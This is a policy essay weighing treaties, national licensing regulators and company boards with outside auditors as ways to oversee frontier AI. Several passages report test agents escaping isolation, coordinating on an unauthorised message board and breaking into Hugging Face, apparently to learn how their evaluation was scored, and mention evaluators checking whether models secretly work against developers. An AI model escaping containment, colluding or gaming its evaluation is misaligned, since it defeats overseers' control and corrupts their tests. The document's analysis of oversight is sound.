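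How successful an international body would need to be depends on the danger. The world has lived with nine nuclear powers. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent AI would be worse than a nuclear weapon because it would pursue its own objectives outside human control, and that governments should therefore prohibit its development. On that view, a single successful violation could be catastrophic for everyone, including the violator. A ban would therefore need much better inspection than the nuclear system has achieved, although governments that accepted the argument would have less reason to cheat.

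Time may be the greatest difficulty. The IAEA opened twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and it took another forty years to get the inspection powers it has today. Guterres has asked for a framework within a year.

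## The case for a national regulator that approves advanced models

A national AI regulator would not need a treaty, so one government could pass a law for the companies on its own territory and enforce it while countries were still negotiating an international framework. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in the United States, so an American regulator alone would cover most of the leading developers.

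Supporters also argue that only a state has the necessary powers. A company's board can delay its own model, and an outside auditor can criticise one, but neither can control a competitor. A government can demand documents, fine a company for hiding an incident and order it to keep a model off the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the voluntary White House accord but argued that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that he sees a legal mandate as the only way to make every company comply.

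### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

Governments already approve dangerous products before anyone can sell or operate them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short on safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In drug approval, the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin human trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. The first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people and is meant to identify harmful effects and a safe dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients with the disease. The third can involve several thousand and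 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA reviewers then take up to a year to decide whether to approve the drug for a stated use and dose. They refuse if the evidence is too weak, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous.

Under this system, an AI developer would test a model in its own laboratory, then with a small group of outside users, and apply for permission at each stage. A general-purpose model is hard to fit into this system because it has no stated use. People may use the same model to draft contracts, tutor children and look for flaws in software. Unlike a pill, which has the same ingredients whoever takes it, a model also changes when customers connect it to other programs or train it further.

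A little statistics shows why this matters. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports the claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At just under that rate, a model that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. The claim also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Drug companies can recruit patients who have the disease, but nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of everything that people will ask a model to do, and some users will deliberately search for requests that make it fail.

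Nuclear licensing starts earlier, because a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor as well as to run it. The company submits a safety analysis that describes the design, possible accidents such as a loss of coolant, and how the plant would contain them. Once the reactor is running, the commission's inspectors work at the site full time, and the commission can order a shutdown.

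Nuclear licensing suits AI better than drug approval in one respect, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own testing, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late. A similar system for AI would require a licence to train a model above a certain size and would place inspectors in the laboratory. But AI developers have no theory that predicts which abilities a model will acquire in training, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate what happens when a pump fails. Reactor licences also run for 40 years, while developers replace their best models within months.

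Aircraft certification relies on calculations about rare failures. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on the rules that apply to a design, and the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and flights that the design meets them. For large passenger aircraft, any failure that could destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test that directly, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

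An AI developer could try to do the same with its safeguards. It might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a separate filter that checks the answers. But one cleverly worded request may get past both, in which case the failures are not independent, and multiplying the two rates makes the system look far safer than it is. The FAA also requires fresh approval for significant changes to a design, and an AI company may change its model or the software around it every few weeks. (The agency lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.)

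### Amodei's plan of November 2026

The most detailed recent proposal from a developer borrows from all three regulators. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The rules would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which describes how each principle would work.

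A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it began training the model, when its own staff started using it, and before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. A government agency or government-authorised private testers would test the model and audit the company. Independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would work inside the company to check how its safeguards operate in practice. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the agency could block its training, internal use or release, as long as the agency followed a clear procedure.

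The remaining two principles concern the pace of development. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend this period. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The delay would give researchers time to study a model before it influenced others. Safety standards would also rise with capability, and the agency could stop the training or use of a model that did not meet the standard for its level.

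The November plan goes further than Anthropic's June proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company's June framework for Congress centred on published safety reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise for repeated violations, Quartz (2026) reported. The November plan puts much more weight on training and internal use, where the summer's incidents began.

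Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for damage caused by its carelessness. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in law. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. Amodei said that no security incident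 had prompted the delay.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports all the audits and reports but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own decisions. He also says AI companies promised embedded evaluators full access but have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argues that slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

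### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks the plan would protect large companies from competition. VandeHei and Allen reported that he called it "regulatory capture" and said big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but companies making small custom models cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same complaint about Amodei's earlier proposals. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a licensing system tends to become a barrier to new firms, and favors standards that practitioners develop from experience.

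The objection has a sound arithmetical basis, because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million.

Supporters answer by exempting small firms. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill in June. Its main duties would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. At that threshold, the hypothetical $20 million would be at most 4% of revenue. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, has several tiers. The commentator amuse notes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that only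 companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

Exemptions of this kind would spare most of the custom models that Sacks has in mind. But small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove the safeguards. If the regulator covered these models as well, it would bring back the burden that the exemptions were meant to remove.

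Sacks made a different argument in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. He told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that they led the industry and could slow down whenever they liked, without permission from Washington. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post, in which he also accused them of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. That accusation does not fit Amodei's November plan, which explicitly keeps liability. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down by itself, as Sacks said. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that holds back repeatedly could soon fall behind one that does not.

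### Licensing without a licensing law

The Trump administration rejects licensing in principle. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It instead offers a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release a "covered frontier model" to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

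Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among several possible gaps, along with a narrow definition of covered models and too little time to find the risks. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute, wanted the definition to account for biological and other dangers as well as hacking, and to include models that companies use only internally.

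Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot, so a ban on foreign users can work as a ban on public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a general release around 8 July.

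Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Conner (2026) described a "de facto" system and asked which models it covers and who has seen the rules. He argues the case more fully in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step creates a licence, he says, but the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The process is officially voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

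Analysts with different politics agree with much of this. As early as June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval regime. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, called the result the worst form of licensing because the government acted arbitrarily and after the model's release.

Conner is right about the effect, since OpenAI waited for permission before a general release, as a licence would require. But a company seeking a drug licence knows what it must prove, receives a decision with reasons and can appeal. AI developers have none of this, and the framework is still unpublished. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing by order, because that needs authority from Congress.

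The episode partly supports the case for a regulator, because it shows that a government can take a model off the market within days, but it also shows how an official could misuse that power. Conner imagines the administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them.

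A law may be closer than it was in the summer. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have shown more interest in AI rules than Republicans, though the White House may resist. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the department could then nationalise the technology, which would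 discourage companies from advancing it.

### Europe, the American states and China

Outside the federal government, regulators already have binding powers over AI developers, but only China generally requires official clearance before a public launch.

| Regulator | Main duties of developers | Penalties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Document models; for the most powerful, also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, after release |
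| California, under SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Pass a security assessment and register a public service before launch | Warnings, fines and suspension | Yes, before and after release |

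The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which holds the formal powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can launch a general-purpose model without a certificate, so the system is closer to supervision than to drug approval. The recall power covers only the European market.

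California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each large developer write its own safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company fails to publish it or does not follow it. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This gives officials some view of models that the public cannot yet buy, but they cannot reject a framework for being too weak. New York's law is similar, with a faster deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's financial regulator. (Illinois adds compulsory outside audits.)

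California may go further. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that in November the state published recommendations for emergency powers and for baseline safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. It warns that neither these recommendations nor the similar federal proposals clearly define the evidence that would justify a shutdown. In its comparison of state and European rules, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that differences in definitions and scope have often held up AI legislation.

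China's process is the closest to a licence. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public tests it on at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. It submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration, which may run its own tests before adding the service to a register. The questions mostly concern content, including political content, and the rules for public services do not cover models that a company uses only for research. The process therefore shows that a government can check many AI services before launch, but it provides little evidence about whether a government could detect a dangerous model during training.

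The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, argues that China turned registration into a veto over what AI products may say, and that requiring White House approval could do the same. A company that cannot earn money without official permission has a strong reason to accept unrelated demands. This concern applies to any licensing body, though a law that limited the grounds for refusal to specified dangers would give the company a basis for challenging a refusal in court.

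### Speed and expertise

Sacks's other main objection is delay. In August he compared an agency that approves models to the DMV, the American office where drivers queue for licences, and said the FDA and FAA take years to approve new products. If AI companies had to wait as long, he said, China would win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the remarks.

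Nobody in this debate has proposed a wait of several years, which would be impossible for products that last a few months. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 lasted about 12 days, though it is not public how thoroughly the government tested the model in that time. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would let a company sell a new model but not use it to build better ones.

That restriction could still erode the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait is half of a six-month lead, and it would apply again after each major advance. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead in other ways. He wants Congress to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres and stop the theft of model weights, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei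 calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If export controls fail, Sacks's objection to the delay becomes much stronger.

Rule-making can also be too slow, because an American agency usually has to publish a draft rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect, which can take longer than a generation of models. A law could set broad duties and let the agency update the tests, much as Amodei's plan lets it extend the waiting period, but this gives officials more discretion. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

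The lack of expertise may be harder to fix than the lack of speed. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, considers defining a "covered frontier model" the most difficult part of the June order, because such systems are unpredictable and increasingly act on their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework specified limits on state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on, most of which policymakers would still have to create.

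Congress is considering two ways to find enough people qualified to assess advanced models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license private organisations to assess the largest developers. Private assessors may recruit engineers more easily because they do not have to follow government pay scales. But if only a few organisations qualify, each appointment could take months, and the shortage could hold up a model as effectively as a ban. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check every year whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent.

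## The case for company board committees and outside auditors

A developer can, without waiting for a law, monitor its own models, hire an outside auditor to check the monitoring, and have a committee of its directors make managers fix what the auditor finds. Six companies promised to do this in the White House accord of September 2026. Supporters like the approach because it can start at once and needs no new agency.

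Supporters of company oversight mainly argue that developers know their systems best. Engineers work with a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and they hold the logs of what it did. If it misbehaves, they can cut off its access within minutes, whereas a regulator would have to hear about the problem and find legal grounds to act. Companies also have reasons to take safety seriously, according to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he said that companies need a sceptical public to trust their products, and that many of their staff worry about what they have seen in unreleased models.

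National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. A duty to have effective controls, and to let qualified outsiders test them, could stay the same while the tests changed. This is a good argument for audits, but it supports compulsory audits as much as voluntary ones.

Commercial pressure is the main reason for doubt. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a company will move money and computing power into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable. In 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. Even honest managers in that position may judge their own controls too kindly, so it matters a great deal whether directors and auditors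 can overrule them.

### The four layers of the White House accord

President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The signatories called for four layers of controls and audits.

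A developer testing agents that should have no internet access could have four layers of safeguards in case one reaches an outside computer. The first is internal controls, which should detect the connection and let staff stop the test. These controls also cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, during both training and deployment. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, for instance by staging an escape, and makes sure that engineers close any gap. The third is an independent auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives reports from everyone involved and has to ensure that the company fixes the problems.

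Board committees exist because managers may ignore warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from the internal team might have intervened. But OpenAI already had a board safety committee at the time, so having one is not enough.

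The accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also does not say who may serve as an auditor, how auditors should test the controls or whether anyone will publish the results, as National Law Review points out. Most importantly, no finding, however serious, obliges a company to halt a training run or delay a release, although directors must see that problems are "remediated". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can still define the scope of their own oversight. AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

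Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment. By law those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He says a government lawyer would strike out the accord's central phrase, in which the signatories "believe each company should" adopt the four layers, because nobody could show that a company had broken it.

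He is right about that phrase, but the accord ends more firmly, with "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The firmer wording could matter in law. Mehta explained that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The FTC would still have to prove the breach, which is hard when the promise is to have "robust" controls.

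Public deadlines make a breach easier to prove. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. A company without an auditor in January will have missed a public deadline. But meeting the deadlines would not show that the audit is good, since the companies will write the standards themselves.

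Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but declined to sign the accord, Stan reported. Amodei, who signed, called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California praised the balance between regulation and room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's hacking incidents.

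### The Super Intelligence Force

The Associated Press reported that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". It would have been the only part of the plan to monitor all the companies at once. He did not name possible members or explain how it would work, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

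On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by four serving officials. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is in charge. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

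The task force has no legal authority or budget, and its assignment is much broader than the accord. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reported that it is supposed to keep America ahead in AI as well as protect Americans' interests, and that Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high". The task force has still become the accord's informal supervisor, because its members negotiated the December deadlines with the companies. Nobody has said what it would do if a company missed a deadline.

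Its members do have powers in their regular jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped from their test environments, according to Stan. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a task force that the Justice Department has set up to coordinate AI cases and deal with Clayton's group. This gives the companies some reason to cooperate. It also means that Ferguson is helping to coordinate a voluntary scheme while investigating two of the companies in it and an auditor that one of them uses.

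### What happened to earlier committees

Technology companies have tried several kinds of internal oversight before. The bodies differed greatly in what they could block.

| Body | Who appoints the members | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI ethics council (2019) | Google | Nothing |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board (as of November 2023) | The existing directors | Any company decision; it could also dismiss the chief executive |
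| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (since 2024) | OpenAI's board | The release of a model |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | The existing trustees, after Anthropic chose the first group | Nothing directly; it elects directors, who can replace the chief executive |
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Meta chose the co-chairs, who helped to choose the rest | Meta's decision to keep or remove a particular post |

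Google announced its council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The council existed only at Google's discretion, so the company could end it as soon as it became embarrassing.

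OpenAI's board had as much formal power as a company board can have. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

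A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether directors could stop a dangerous model. But directors who tried would also face staff and investors who have a great deal of money at stake and can leave or threaten to. A board that can't explain its reasons publicly will struggle to keep their support. An outside audit could give directors evidence to point to when they explain a decision.

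OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can delay a model's release until the company addresses its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got the company to commit to preserving this power, so it can no longer abolish the committee as easily as Google abolished its council.

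However, the committee's best-known power is over releases, and a decision at that stage would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. According to Nautilus, OpenAI decided in late September not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The committee exists to make that kind of decision, but this one came after the incidents had put the company under intense public pressure.

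Anthropic's trust works more slowly. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. They chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These directors owe their seats to people who do not profit from a faster release. But the trust can only influence a particular model through the board, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Nobody outside the company can be sure how the trust would hold up in a dispute like OpenAI's.

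Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record of overruling a company, though it deals with posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the safety of AI models. It has often reversed Meta's decisions on individual posts, and Meta has to comply unless doing so would break the law. Its members are lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians. Meta placed $130 million in a trust for the board in 2019, which protects it from annual budget cuts.

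Meta has kept more control over general policy, where the board can only make recommendations. In 2021 the board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech without consulting the board, which later criticised Meta for acting hastily. A similar body for AI might review individual incidents well but still have no say in a decision to train a much more powerful model.

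### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. Under a law Congress passed in 2002, after Enron collapsed, a committee of independent directors must hire a listed company's auditor, the auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting, and a public oversight board inspects the audit firms.

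The accord includes the independent committee but does not require the committee to hire the auditor, so managers could choose the firm that will judge their work. It also has no equivalent of the oversight board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to this gap when she asks who will audit the AI auditors, though her firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would benefit from a market that demanded accredited ones.

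The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

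The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. The repeat measurements probably mattered a good deal, as an invented example shows. An auditor has a contract worth $5 million a year and expects to keep it for four more years. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, so honesty has an expected cost of

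0.3 × 4 × $5 million = $6 million

If *q* is the chance that somebody discovers a softened report, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose in fines and other business, honesty pays only when

*q* × *L* > $6 million

With a 5% chance of discovery, the loss would have to exceed $120 million. If regular rechecking raises the chance to 30%, a loss of just over $20 million is enough.

Independent auditing is harder for AI partly because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor that offends one of them loses a large part of its possible market. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits, because a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney with a standard instrument, and none exists for alignment. Two competent evaluators could examine the same model and disagree in good faith, which makes it difficult to tell a softened report from a mistaken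 one.

### What an auditor gets to see

An auditor who can only send prompts to a finished model learns only how it responds to those prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should also be able to examine the model's internal workings and the company's records of how it built and tested the model. Auditors could then look for hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts may never bring out, and check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran.

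In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements giving four evaluators this broader kind of access. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and earlier versions of a model, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

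Apollo Research will test whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in two separate assessments, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct problems. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

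Goodfire's work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than auditing, and an organisation that helps correct a model should not also certify it. The other three tasks fit the third layer of the accord better. But OpenAI chose all four evaluators, and no law stops it from choosing others next time.

### METR's investigation and the three dismissals

METR had already shown what an outside evaluator can contribute when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

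These findings made OpenAI look worse than a simple security lapse would have, and the public had more reason to believe them because they did not come from OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for letting METR investigate. METR has long had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore had less to lose than a commercial auditor, but it still needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' reasoning.

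On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of his job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

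The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, including model weights, customer data and unfixed security flaws, and it can't let every employee decide what to share. But an evaluator often needs employees to explain a log or mention a problem that managers have left out. Employees who think they could be fired over a conversation will say less, even if the company had sound reasons for dismissing their colleagues. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

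The agreements that OpenAI announced a month later include discussions with its researchers, so the company evidently accepts that evaluators need them. The remaining problem is who decides what researchers can discuss. A contract could state in advance which subjects are off limits and let staff speak freely about the rest. The board committee, rather than the managers under review, could settle disputes. The contract could also give the evaluator the right to publish its conclusions after removing agreed secrets, and require the committee's consent before the company ended the contract early.

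California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues responsible for the matter, but it does not list private evaluators. An employee who gives the same information to an evaluator such as METR could therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the government. This is an odd result if outside evaluators are supposed to make government involvement less necessary.

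### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of a broader bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

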